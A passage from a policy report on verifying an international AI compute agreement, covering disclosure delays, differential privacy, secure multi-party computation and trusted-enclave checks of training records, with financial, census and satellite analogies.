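| Customer identity | When the contract ends | Until then, or longer if the work was sensitive |
| Address of a military site | When the site closes | No automatic release |

A fixed date is easy to enforce because nobody has to decide whether the data are still sensitive, but it doesn't account for the developer's plans. If the secretariat published every run a year after it ended, a developer that needed fourteen months for testing would have its unreleased model exposed. A developer that launched after three months would get nine more months of secrecy than it needed.

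Linking release to the model's launch would solve that problem but let the developer decide when the data is released. A company could keep a powerful model for its own use and never launch it, and a military model might never be launched. These are among the models other states would most want to know about. The agreement would also have to define a launch, since a developer might first offer a model to a few customers.

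The best rule is probably to release the data at launch or a year after the run ends, whichever comes first. A developer with a good reason could apply for more time. If the secretariat had received a hash of the original report, as described earlier, readers could check that nobody had changed it while it was secret.

### Bonds, shares and oil

Financial regulators have used caps and delays for years. In the United States, brokers must report corporate bond trades within 15 minutes, and the public sees the price almost immediately. But FINRA, which oversees brokers, hides the exact size of large trades. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 25-17*, a trade of more than $5 million in relatively safe bonds appears as "5MM+", and one of more than $1 million in riskier bonds as "1MM+". The full sizes become available six months after the quarter ends.

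Dealers want this secrecy because they often buy a large block of bonds and then have to resell it, and competitors who knew about the block could trade against them. In 2019, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 19-12* proposed a trial that would have raised the caps to $10 million and $5 million but hidden everything about larger trades for 48 hours. Supporters said dealers would become more willing to handle large trades. Critics replied that the danger was exaggerated and that the change would favour large traders over small ones. The caps are still $5 million and $1 million.

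The delay would have covered trades above $10 million, which made up only 1.2 per cent of trades in the safer bonds between 2013 and 2017 but 32.6 per cent of the value traded. AI training is probably just as uneven, with a few huge runs accounting for much of the computing. Capping reported sizes works in the bond market because traders mainly need to know the price, but it would work badly in an AI agreement because the other states want to know the size of the largest runs.

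US rules instead let large investors in American shares delay disclosure. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), from the US markets regulator, explains that managers with at least $100 million in the relevant shares and similar securities must report their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. A manager who buys shares on 1 January and keeps them may not have to reveal this until the middle of May. Because the report covers only holdings at the end of the quarter, it never has to include shares bought in January and sold in February. An AI inventory with the same design would miss chips that a state brought in for a short run and then moved elsewhere.

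A manager can ask the SEC to keep some holdings confidential for longer. The instructions for these requests cover the harm that disclosure would cause and how long the manager wants the holdings kept confidential. A box on the public form shows that the manager has made a request. An AI agreement could use a similar box, so that readers would at least know when something was missing.

Mutual funds report their holdings to their regulator, the SEC, more often than to the public. The SEC planned in 2024 to publish these holdings every month, but National Law Review's *Fast Track to Fine-Tuned* describes a February 2026 proposal under which funds would still report to the SEC monthly, but only every third month's report would be published, 60 days after the quarter ends. The proposal responds partly to the fear that traders will buy ahead of a fund that is gradually building a holding. The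 Investment Company Institute, which represents the funds and so has an interest in less disclosure, argues in *Millions of Investors Could Feel Unintended Consequences of Upcoming SEC Reporting Rules* (2026) that AI makes it easier for traders to work out a fund's strategy from its published holdings.

A national regulator backs each of these rules. Oil statistics are a closer match for a monitoring store because governments pool the data. Under the Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI), national authorities voluntarily submit figures for the previous two months by the 25th of each month. The figures are published in a free database that shows each country separately.

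Many countries report late or not at all. For the second half of 2025, JODI rated only 52 per cent of participants "good" for submitting regularly, 39 per cent for timeliness and 44 per cent for completeness. The United States was rated good on all three measures, and China and Russia on none. Iran, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had sent nothing for at least a year. Some governments delay their reports until they have every figure, so JODI encourages them to send partial data first.

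The ratings do not show how many governments were protecting secrets and how many were short of staff. But oil figures are probably less sensitive than records of AI training, so a voluntary store of AI monitoring data could have even larger gaps.

### When late data cannot warn

A delay that protects companies can be too long to warn other states in time. Suppose a developer secretly starts the nearly four-month run from the earlier examples on 1 January and finishes it around 26 April. If the secretariat followed the timetable for share holdings, the first quarter's data would not be due until 15 May, almost three weeks after the run ended. On the oil timetable, January's figures would arrive by 25 February, two months before the run ended.

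Daley argues that if a system detects a banned run only after the model has been trained and copied, the finding is informative but comes too late to serve as a warning. He wants checks during training and a rapid process for challenging suspicious runs.

The mutual fund rules suggest a compromise in which the technical panel would receive exact figures within days, while other readers waited for the coarse or delayed version. Incidents would still need a separate system of urgent notices. States without a trusted expert on the panel would have to rely on the panel's judgement until the exact figures came out and they could check it. The prospect of later exposure might deter a government that expected to face penalties for years, but it would do much less to deter one that believed a few months' lead would be decisive.

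## Can random noise protect published statistics?

A government that knows its own companies' figures can learn about other contributors' data by subtracting those figures from an exact total, or by adding chips until a rounded total changes. Both methods work because the published figure follows from the data by a fixed rule. A secretariat could instead add a random amount to each figure before publishing it. Differential privacy is the standard way to decide how much to add. It sets a mathematical limit on how much one contributor's data can change the probability of any published result.

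### The definition

Take two versions of the secretariat's records, x and y, which are identical except that one leaves out a single contributor. A publishing procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S]

The same must hold with x and y swapped. Here e is about 2.718, and the secretariat chooses the number epsilon (ε), often called the privacy-loss budget. The Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) describes a scale for ε from perfect privacy and low accuracy at zero to perfect accuracy and low privacy at infinity.

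Suppose a competitor thinks there is an even chance that a developer contributed to a total. With ε at 1, the published figure can multiply those odds by at most 2.7, which raises the competitor's confidence from 50 to at most 73 per cent. The limit is about 52 per cent with ε at 0.1 and 98 per cent with ε at 4.

The amount of noise also depends on the statistic's sensitivity, which is the most that adding or removing one contributor can change the statistic. In the Laplace mechanism, the secretariat computes the true figure and adds a random number from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. The distribution's scale is the sensitivity divided by ε. Its standard deviation, which measures the typical error, is about 1.41 times the scale.

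This has two advantages over the rules that statistical offices use for totals. The guarantee holds even if all the other contributors pool what they know, and ε, unlike the p in the p% rule, does not have to stay secret.

### Eight developers

Suppose eight developers report their computing, the secretariat counts no more than 10 units from each, and the true total is 30. One developer can change the total by at most 10, so if ε is 1, the noise has a scale of 10 and a standard deviation of about 14 units, nearly half the total. The secretariat might publish 41, 22 or 4. About one release in 20 would be wrong by at least 30 units.

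The noise protects the developers. If seven of the eight developers, each capped at 10 units, know that they hold 22 between them, they can work out from an exact total of 30 that the eighth holds 8. A published figure of 41 would suggest that the eighth holds 19, which is above the cap, so they would learn very little. But everybody else would also learn very little beyond what they already knew from the cap, which is that the total could not exceed 80.

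With a thousand similar developers, the true total would be 3,750. The noise would still be about 14 units, because it depends on the cap and ε, not on the number of contributors. The error would therefore be less than half a per cent.

A count of developers needs less noise than a total of their computing. The number of developers above some threshold has a sensitivity of 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the true number is three, the published figure, rounded to a whole number, would be exactly right about 39 per cent of the time and within one about 78 per cent of the time. The figure could show whether frontier development is spreading from three companies to ten, but not whether a fourth has joined.

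### One run or a whole developer?

A claim of differential privacy means little until someone specifies what counts as a single contributor. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a narrow version called *event-level privacy*, in which the two sets of records being compared differ by one event, such as one transaction. For AI, the event could be a training run.

Suppose the secretariat publishes the number of runs above a threshold each year, and no developer completes more than 12. Hiding any one run takes noise of about 1.4. Hiding everything a developer reports takes noise of about 17, because removing that developer could lower the count by 12. If the secretariat uses the smaller amount, the guarantee for the whole record of a developer with 12 runs is only ε = 12. The odds a competitor assigns to a guess about that record could then shift by a factor of more than 160,000.

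A competitor usually wants to know about a rival's overall activity, such as whether it has stopped experimenting and started one long run. Run-level protection would be a poor defence against that. States have the same problem on a larger scale. If a country has three developers, each protected at ε = 1, the country as a whole has only the weaker protection of ε = 3.

### Repeated releases

Each new release reveals a little more, and under the basic rule the epsilons add up. Four quarterly releases at ε = 1 give a total ε of 4, which raises the limit on the competitor's confidence from 73 to 98 per cent. For example, if the true total stays at 30 all year, anyone can average the four published figures and cut the noise from 14 units to 7. After ten years of unchanged data, the average would be accurate to about 2 units.

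The secretariat could instead fix a budget of 1 for the whole ten years and divide it among the 40 releases. Each release would then have an ε of 0.025 and noise of about 566 units, almost 19 times the total being published. Tighter accounting can reduce the calculated privacy loss from many releases with a small ε, but each new release still adds to it.

Extra tables also use up the privacy budget. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) notes that privacy loss grows with the number of queries. A quarterly table by country and another by chip type, each at ε = 1, would add up to ε = 8 a year, because every developer appears in both. A single table that puts each developer in only one cell uses no more of the budget than a single count.

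The basic rule may be too strict for AI, because it treats a ten-year-old chip count as no less valuable than a new one. A secretariat could reasonably allow more privacy loss for outdated data. Publishing figures on training runs only in the quarter they ended would also help, because each run would then appear once. A chip inventory is harder to protect because the same chips appear in it every quarter.

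### When one developer dominates

The cap of 10 units can also make the published total much too low. Suppose the largest of the eight developers has 60 units and the other seven have 20 between them. The real total is 80, but the secretariat counts only 10 of the 60 and gets 30 before adding any noise. Raising the cap to 60 would fix this, but the noise would then have a standard deviation of about 85 units, which is more than the real total.

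*Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (2023) describes the same dilemma in American business statistics, where a single hospital or large retailer may provide most of the jobs in a rural area. A low cap produces large systematic error, and a high cap produces large random error. The paper is equally critical of older methods such as the p% rule, which offer no formal guarantee and can reveal information about large contributors.

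One response is to give large contributors weaker protection. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) argues that a further disclosure does large firms less harm because they often have to make public statements about the same figures. This holds for a large civilian data centre whose owner has announced its chip count, but much less for utilisation or training schedules, which the biggest developers have the most reason to hide.

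More recent work aims to hide a firm's exact size while still showing that it is large. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) sets an interval around each firm's true value and limits how well any statistical test can distinguish two values within it. Its experiments use confidential US records of employment and wages. In a much simpler version, the secretariat could set the noise to hide any change of up to 6 units at ε = 1. The noise would have a standard deviation of about 8.5 units, or 11 per cent of the total of 80. This could completely hide a developer with 5 units. Readers might learn that the largest developer had roughly 60 units, but they would struggle to tell 57 from 63.

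An error of 11 per cent would be tolerable in a public report. But the secretariat could no longer promise to hide everything about the largest developer, and that developer would have to agree to this.

### Which AI statistics would suit noise?

These are judgements, based on the arithmetic above:

| Statistic | Suitable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total chips in 2,000 small clusters | Yes | Many contributors of similar size |
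| Incidents by category | Yes, for common categories | Noise of 1.4 hardly affects a count of 60 but could swamp a count of 2 |
| Number of developers above a threshold | For rough trends | An error of one or two is common |
| Total compute of eight developers | No | The noise is nearly half the total |
| Totals dominated by two rival states | No | Hiding either state would hide the total |
| Number of undeclared runs | No | The noise hides the single case that matters |

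If 2,000 small clusters hold 800,000 chips in total and none has more than 1,000, noise of about 1,400 chips changes the total by less than 0.2 per cent. The noise protects individual clusters, so a company that owned 50 of them would have a weaker guarantee. Incident counts have the same limitation. If a developer could file up to 20 reports, hiding all of them would require noise of 28 reports, compared with 1.4 to hide one.

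The last row of the table shows the most serious objection to using noise for verification. Differential privacy is designed to stop anyone from detecting a single record, including the record of an undeclared run that a monitor wants to find. Suppose the secretariat published the number of undeclared runs each quarter at ε = 1, and a state raised an alarm whenever the figure was suspiciously high. If the state accepted false alarms in 5 per cent of quarters, it would detect a single violation less than 14 per cent of the time. Noise could therefore protect the public reports, but it could not replace the technical panel.

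Noise would not protect the secretariat's stored data either. The secretariat needs the exact figures to compute a total before it adds noise, and according to slides for NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, the method does not necessarily protect data on a hacked server.

### The 2020 US census

The largest test of differential privacy, the 2020 US census, used data about people. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), the Census Bureau decided in 2017 that its older methods would not protect the census against known kinds of attack. Faster computers and commercial databases had made it easier to put names back on anonymous records.

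The new system added noise to counts at every level from the whole country down to the city block. Software then adjusted the results so that no place had a negative number of people and the blocks added up to the right totals. The system left each state's total population exact.

Choosing ε was difficult. The Census Bureau used 0.25 in a 2018 test and warned that the results might be too inaccurate for anything except testing the system. Users of later trial files complained of unacceptably large errors, which the Bureau's *New DAS Phase* attributes to the fixed budget for those files. In June 2021 the Bureau chose a total of 19.61 for the data that states use to draw voting districts. Its *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics; July 1 Webinar* divides this into 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing.

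The Bureau had looked for the smallest privacy-loss budget that would meet its accuracy targets. One target was that, in places with at least 500 people, the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group should be within five percentage points of its share in the census count at least 95 per cent of the time. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022), a technical account of the system, acknowledges that existing research gave very little guidance on how to trade one kind of accuracy against another.

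Ron Jarmin, the Bureau's acting director, said the settings struck the best balance between usable statistics and privacy (quoted at the time by News Center Maine). But in the formula above, an ε of 19.61 would let someone's odds shift by a factor of more than 300 million. The real protection may be much better than that, because the Bureau used a related definition with its own accounting, and 19.61 is a ceiling for the whole set of tables. *Census TopDown* (2022), an outside study, called the system's overall privacy guarantees "poorly understood".

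Alabama sued to block the system but later dropped the case, and mapmakers across the country used the noisy data. In 2025, a senator claimed that the noise had given Democrats extra seats in Congress. The noise could not have done this, because seats are allocated using state totals, which contained no noise. Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes* traces how the claim spread.

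On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise from all statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The two bureaus must use coarsening instead, with suppression as a last resort. A spokesperson said that "indiscriminate" noise had undermined confidence in the figures, but did not reply when NPR asked for examples (Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026)).

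The ban also has drawbacks. Census officials conceded in August that they would no longer be able to publish some data (Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, 2026). The first results of the 2025 American Community Survey, a large annual household survey, came out six weeks late. Salil Vadhan, a computer scientist who had advised the Bureau on differential privacy, expects the survey to need "very, very aggressive coarsening and suppression" (Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*).

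### Would treaty parties accept inexact figures?

North Carolina's budget office reports that census officials have said noise erodes trust because advanced techniques are hard to explain (North Carolina OSBM, 2026). The officials were defending a new policy, but their concern is reasonable. Noise in American statistics led to accusations that seats in Congress had been stolen, so a government that disliked the published figure for its rival's computing would be unlikely to give the secretariat the benefit of the doubt. Keeping the most important figures exact might not help, since people made those accusations even though the state totals were exact.

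The politics of choosing ε would also differ. The census budget rose after complaints from people who wanted accurate data. Under a treaty, the states supplying the data would help set the budget, and those with the most to hide would push for a low ε, which means more noise.

States would probably accept noise most readily in public reports on incidents or small clusters, where the error is small and no government's compliance depends on the result. For those reports, they could inspect the program that adds the noise, test it on made-up data and each contribute to the random numbers so that no single state controlled them. They could not check the noise in a particular figure afterwards, because anyone who knew the amount added could subtract it and recover the exact total.

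## Can rivals compute joint totals without pooling their figures?

Noise and coarsening protect what the secretariat publishes, but the secretariat still has to hold the exact figures. Secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic protocols, removes that need by letting several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. For a simple total, the arithmetic is easy enough to do by hand.

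### Adding secret numbers

Suppose three countries have 40, 25 and 10 units of computing and want to learn only the total. Each country splits its figure into three pieces, called shares, and sends one to each of three servers run by different organisations. All sums are modulo 1000, which means keeping only the last three digits, so 1,025 becomes 25.

Country A picks its first two shares at random, say 513 and 702. It then chooses the third, 825, so that the three add up to 2,040, which is 40 modulo 1000. The other countries do the same:

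| | Secret figure | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40 | 513 | 702 | 825 |
| Country B | 25 | 310 | 608 | 107 |
| Country C | 10 | 94 | 451 | 465 |
| Sum modulo 1000 | 75 | 917 | 761 | 397 |

Each server adds up its own column and announces only the result. The three results come to 2,075, so the total is 75.

No single share reveals an input. Even if servers 1 and 2 exchanged their shares, they would have only 513 and 702 for country A, and the missing share could be anything from 0 to 999. Those two shares would reveal nothing about country A's input beyond what the published total reveals, no matter how much computing power was used.

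Cryptographers call this additive secret sharing. The modulus has to be larger than any possible total, or the sum will wrap round and come out too small. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) uses a modulus of 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A large training run takes far more operations than that, so developers would have to report in bigger units, such as 10²⁰ FLOP.

### Who has to be trusted?

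In this example, the inputs stay secret unless all three servers collude. But any one server can stop the calculation by withholding its result, because the other two results reveal nothing about the total. The last server to announce can also work out the total before anyone else and then refuse to announce its own result.

Other designs make it harder for a server to abort the computation but easier for servers to collude. One splits each number using a simpler version of the method described earlier for splitting a decryption key, with points on a random line instead of a parabola. Any two of three servers can rebuild a number, so losing one server does not destroy the data, but two dishonest servers can read everything.

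The servers might also break the rules. Varkel (2026), in *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat*, distinguishes passive adversaries, who follow the protocol but try to learn extra information from the messages they see, from active ones, who may do anything. If server 3 were active, it could announce 407 instead of 397. The total would become 85, and no one could spot the error from the published numbers. Protocols that guard against this add checks, which take more computing. Rival states would need those checks, although several of the best-known real systems have done without them.

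### Releasing one bit

Sometimes a monitor needs to know only whether a total has reached a cap. The servers can answer that question without revealing the total.

Suppose the cap is 60. Working only with shares, the servers calculate 100 + 75 − 60. The answer is 115, though nobody sees it. Its hundreds digit is 1 because the total has reached the cap. A total of 45 would have given 85, with a hundreds digit of 0. (The trick works as long as the total and the cap are both below 100.)

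To read that one digit, the servers jointly generate a random mask. Each server holds shares of the mask's digits, but none knows the number. Suppose the mask is 648. The servers subtract it from the hidden 115 and publish the result, which is 467 modulo 1000. That result is as random as the mask, so it reveals nothing about the 115. The servers then add the mask back digit by digit, still using shares and carrying as in school arithmetic, and reveal only the hundreds digit.

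This is a decimal version of the protocol in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues. The servers can add shares without communicating, but carrying digits involves multiplication, which requires them to communicate. The paper's improved protocol compares two 32-bit numbers in fewer than ten rounds of messages.

Treaty members could use this method for the inventory check. A state would enter its chip count and declared runs as shares, and the servers would reveal only whether its unexplained capacity was below the threshold. The state with 200,000 H100s in the earlier example would fail, but a pass-or-fail result could not show whether it had used the spare capacity innocently, so someone would still have to look at more detailed records.

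The treaty would also have to fix the cap in advance. Anyone who can keep choosing new caps can halve the range of possible totals with each answer, so 12 answers are enough to find the exact total among about 4,000 possibilities.

### Beets, pay, hackers and satellites

In January 2008, Danish farmers needed to trade contracts for growing sugar beet, and they used this halving method to find a price. Each bid listed how much a farmer would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. Danisco, the country's only buyer of beet, could have learned a good deal about a farmer's finances from a bid and used that information when renegotiating contracts. But the growers' association could not run the auction without Danisco, which administered the contracts.

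Danisco, the association and a research project therefore ran one server each. The auction had 1,229 bidders and transferred about 25,000 tons of production rights. The computation took about thirty minutes, according to ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*. The three servers were ordinary laptops, and a quarterly total for a few hundred data centres would require much less computation, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to prevent an AI version.

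Bogetoft and colleagues, who ran the third server, think the method also saved the parties a long argument over who could see the bids and who would be liable for a leak. That would be attractive in a treaty negotiation. However, none of the three parties seriously suspected the others of sabotage, so they used a protocol that was secure only against passive adversaries. They also decided not to guard against cheating by bidders, which they considered too unlikely to justify the effort.

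The Boston pay-gap study began with a similar problem, since nobody was willing to hold the companies' raw salary data. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* describes the solution, in which each company adds a huge random number to each of its pay totals. The university receives the disguised totals, and an independent third party receives the random numbers and adds them up. The university then subtracts that sum from the sum of the disguised totals to get the combined pay without seeing any one company's figures.

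In 2017 the study covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies, about 16 per cent of the Greater Boston workforce. For every dollar a white man earned, white women earned 75 cents, Asian women 71, black women 52 and Hispanic women 49. These results come from *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, by Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, who built the system. The two organisations handling the data could have colluded to read every company's figures, but both wanted the study to succeed and had no reason to do so. In 2025 Massachusetts chose the same technology for a statewide pay reporting system.

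Mistakes are hard to fix when nobody can see the data. Lapets and colleagues ran a second project, with nine companies, on a platform that accepted figures only up to about 4.3 billion. One company's figure was larger. The team raised the limit partway through without seeing anyone's data, but in the process it learned that this company's figure was above 4.3 billion. This did no harm, because the company's public earnings reports implied as much.

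*SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest parallel to AI incident reports, a system for pooling data on companies' losses from cyberattacks. The system uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data while it stays encrypted. According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, seven companies with an average of 50,000 employees contributed data on 50 incidents. Three kinds of security failure had each caused more than $1 million in total losses. One involved unauthorised network ports, which every company said it had blocked.

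Every participant's key is needed to unlock SCRAM's result, so any company can block it. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most and which defenses have the highest ROI?* says many companies wanted to see the first results before contributing their own data. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that the system could only count and add, that staff had to enter data by hand on machines with no network connection, and that one company's data was in the wrong format. Researchers later used SCRAM for a survey of local governments, and Weitzner (2024) reports a sample of 84 in *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters and How to Get it Done Securely*.

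Satellite operators have the problem most like that of rival states, and they have made the least progress on it. An American and a Russian satellite collided in February 2009, although telescope tracking had suggested they would miss. Precise data from either satellite would have shown the danger, but operators keep such data secret for commercial and military reasons. Kamm and Willemson's *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis* (2013) showed that operators could compute the probability of a collision without revealing their orbits.

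Scientific American's *Cryptographers Could Prevent Satellite Collisions*, however, reported that the secure calculation took 90 seconds for each pair of satellites, compared with milliseconds for an ordinary one. Checking 1,000 pairs one after another would take 25 hours. Nobody was using the protocols in practice when the article appeared. Lage, Hörmann and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a version with homomorphic encryption. Varkel tested part of a system called ShareSat on European Space Agency data in 2026, but it was still in development.

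### What the answer gives away

These protocols hide everything except the result, but a party can sometimes work out another's input from the result. When only two parties compute a sum, each can always find the other's figure by subtracting its own. Adding more parties reduces this risk only as much as it does for totals published by statistical offices.

*Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 thesis by Magrefty at the university that built SCRAM, treated the system's published totals as a set of equations and limits, and found that they revealed sensitive information about individual participants. In the simplest case, only one company would have suffered a given type of attack, so the total loss for that type would be that company's loss.

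The usual remedy is to require a minimum number of participants. One sample privacy rule in the system that Wagh and colleagues describe sets the minimum at 100, far more than the number of frontier developers. The servers could instead add random noise before revealing the total. Nobody, including the secretariat, would then have the exact total, but the noisy total for eight developers would still be almost useless.

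Two states could choose a different question. If the United States had 60 units of computing and China had 40, they would learn the following:

| Question | Answer | What the United States learns | What China learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the total? | 100 | China has 40 | The United States has 60 |
| Is the total above 110? | No | China has at most 50 | The United States has at most 70 |
| Who has more? | The United States | China has less than 60 | The United States has more than 40 |
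| Did both pass the inventory check? | Yes | China passed | The United States passed |

The answer to the last question reveals the least. If it is no, a state that passed learns that the other failed, but a state that failed learns nothing about the other.

### False figures

Secure computation does not show whether an input is true, so a dishonest state can learn more than an honest one. If China entered 10 instead of 40, the servers would correctly compute a total of 70. China could subtract its false 10 and learn that the United States had 60, while the United States would wrongly conclude that China had 10.

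Designers often assume that participants supply correct data. *Reduce to the Max* (2011), which presents a method for adding private network statistics, makes this assumption. *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) makes a similar one, arguing that organisations can build long-lasting relationships in which cheats eventually get caught. This is plausible for companies sharing lists of attackers, but it would be a poor basis for an arms agreement, where one successful deception might be enough to defeat its purpose.

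The servers can reject impossible figures without seeing them. For the Danish auction, Bogetoft and colleagues worked out how to check that the numbers were not too large and that a seller never offered less beet at a higher price, although they left these checks out of the working system. A similar check could reject a chip count larger than a building's power supply could support, but not a false count that was plausible. The servers could also check a figure against the hash of an earlier report, but the parties would need inspections or sealed hardware at the data centre to show that the report itself was true.

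### A version for the United States and China

The two governments would first have to agree on the exact calculation and publish the code. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that a program has an advantage over human inspectors because both sides can examine every byte of it and confirm that it keeps no unnecessary data.

Each side should then write its own software from the published specification. Scientific American notes that this is possible when the protocol is public. They could test the two versions on invented data and compare the answers. Each would also need its own source of random numbers, because anyone who could predict a country's shares could work out its input. The machines also need checking, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board calls for several countries to audit both software and hardware for backdoors.

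With additive sharing, the United States and China could run one server each. Neither would have to trust the other to keep secrets, because the inputs stay hidden unless both servers collude. But either could withdraw, as Russia may have done when its monitoring stations stopped transmitting, and the other would not know whether the reason was a violation, a political quarrel or a broken machine.

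Adding three servers in other countries would make the system harder to stop. If any three of the five servers could rebuild a number, the group could still release a total after two withdrew, although the Danish method of comparing numbers would need all five. As with a split decryption key, allies running three of the servers could read everything. Each government would therefore reject hosts too close to its rival, and the two governments might struggle to find three hosts they would both accept.

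It is unclear whether anyone has tried to compute joint totals of AI compute without pooling the figures. In April 2026, Harack described the nearest known example, a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They inspected each other's code and ran it on private data from more than one organisation, but did not add up anyone's compute. The demonstration relied on special hardware to keep the computation secret. Harack thinks this approach is ready for commercial models, but would not count on it to protect state secrets if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

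## Can sealed hardware check records that no inspector reads?

The special hardware in the OpenMined demonstration was a trusted enclave, a protected area of a processor that hides data from the machine's operator and can report which program is running in it. Enclaves run ordinary software, so they can do much more than add up totals. The secretariat and a developer could agree on a test, and the enclave would run it on the developer's logs, or even on the model itself, without anyone seeing either.

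### Inside an enclave

Suppose the secretariat wants to check that a developer's job logs really add up to the 1.56 × 10²⁶ FLOP it declared. The check would go roughly like this:

1. Both sides read the checking program in advance and approve it. Its only possible outputs are "pass" and "fail".
2. The processor loads the program into an isolated area and encrypts the data there, so that the machine's owner cannot look inside.
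3. The processor measures the program by computing its hash.
4. The processor signs the hash with a private key stored in the chip. This signed statement is the attestation.
5. The developer checks that the signed hash matches the approved program, and only then releases the key that decrypts its logs. The secretariat does the same if it has secret test questions.
6. The program runs. The enclave signs the answer and releases nothing else.

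The answer has to be short because a long one could reveal secrets. Someone who could ask a model inside the enclave any question and read the full reply might gradually learn a great deal about it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the approved program could also restrict the questions, for example by letting a test run the model but not read its individual numbers. The developer could insist on seeing the questions first, but then it could prepare for them.

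### Who holds the machine?

The parties have to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it, and whoever writes the firmware, the built-in software that starts it. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have released or announced enclave technology for AI chips. China would have to believe that Nvidia had not given American intelligence secret access, and the United States would have the same worry about Huawei.

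Past security failures give reason to doubt the technology. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technologies. Manufacturers can fix some firmware remotely but usually cannot fix hardware flaws. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

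Physical custody is the hardest problem. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 in which researchers extracted secrets from enclaves by fitting a device inside the machine. A full fix would require changes to the processor. The paper notes that machines in a well-guarded data centre are harder to attack this way, because an intruder would have to get inside to install the device. Under a treaty, however, the guards would work for the state under inspection, which could take a chip to a laboratory and study it for years. If that state extracted the signing key, it could forge attestations and send the secretariat passes for checks that never ran.

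Baker and colleagues suggest splitting custody of a small cluster of machines. The verifier would supply, guard and operate the machines. The inspected state would control the room around them, search people on the way out and block any cable or radio signal that could carry data away. Each side would guard against the risks that concern it, and would only have to secure a few rooms instead of millions of chips. A guard could still take a bribe, although developers already run that risk in their own data centres. A foreign verifier might also need an export licence to bring the machines in.

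### Commit first, choose later

A sealed machine that re-ran everything would need about as much computing as the original work, so the verifier can re-run only a sample. The developer commits to its records by sending the secretariat a hash of each one as the work happens. For a training run, one record might cover an hour and contain the model's weights at the start, the data it processed and its weights at the end.

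Once the developer can no longer adapt its work to the choices, the secretariat picks some hashes at random. The developer must feed the matching originals into the sealed machine, which hashes them again to confirm that nobody has changed them. The machine then repeats that hour of training and compares the result with the one on record.

If a fraction p of the records is false and the secretariat picks n of them, the chance of picking at least one false record is:

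1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Records picked | If 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

A sample of 300 records works as well for a billion records as for a million, so the amount of checking does not grow with the size of the data centre.

In the earlier inventory example, a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use almost 4 per cent of the computing that the state's 200,000 H100s could do in thirty days. If the state hid the run with false records, and each record stood for the same amount of computing, the secretariat would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one by picking fewer than 80 records. A state with a million chips could hide the same run in less than 1 per cent of its records, and the secretariat would need to pick nearly 400 for the same chance.

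Sealed hardware can check records only if it can detect false ones. AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so re-running a computation may not exactly reproduce an honest developer's results. If the verifier tolerates small differences, developers have some room to cheat. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might fabricate results that look reproducible without having done the work, and that catching this requires further tests.

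The larger gap is that sampling cannot detect a model that a developer trains in secret and never sends a hash for, however many records are checked. The secretariat needs separate evidence that the hashes account for everything the chips did.

### On the chip, around it or on the cable

Designers have proposed several ways to get that evidence, which differ mainly in where they place the monitor. All of them try to release the answer without revealing the secrets, a property Daley calls filterability.

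Baker and colleagues propose six layers of monitoring, used together: security features inside the AI chips, taps on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They intend each layer to be able to verify compliance by itself, so that verification would still work if one failed.

Secure firmware could make a chip issue a signed certificate for every job, without letting the operator skip any. Power meters could show that a cluster had used more electricity than its declared jobs needed. Inspectors could track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction to find undeclared clusters. A cheat will look for the weakest check, so the system is only about as strong as that check.

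The layers that depend on people need the least preparation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, and anyone on a project that large might report a violation. But a government could limit knowledge of a violation to a small, loyal team, and AI systems are taking over more of the engineering, so fewer people may need to know.

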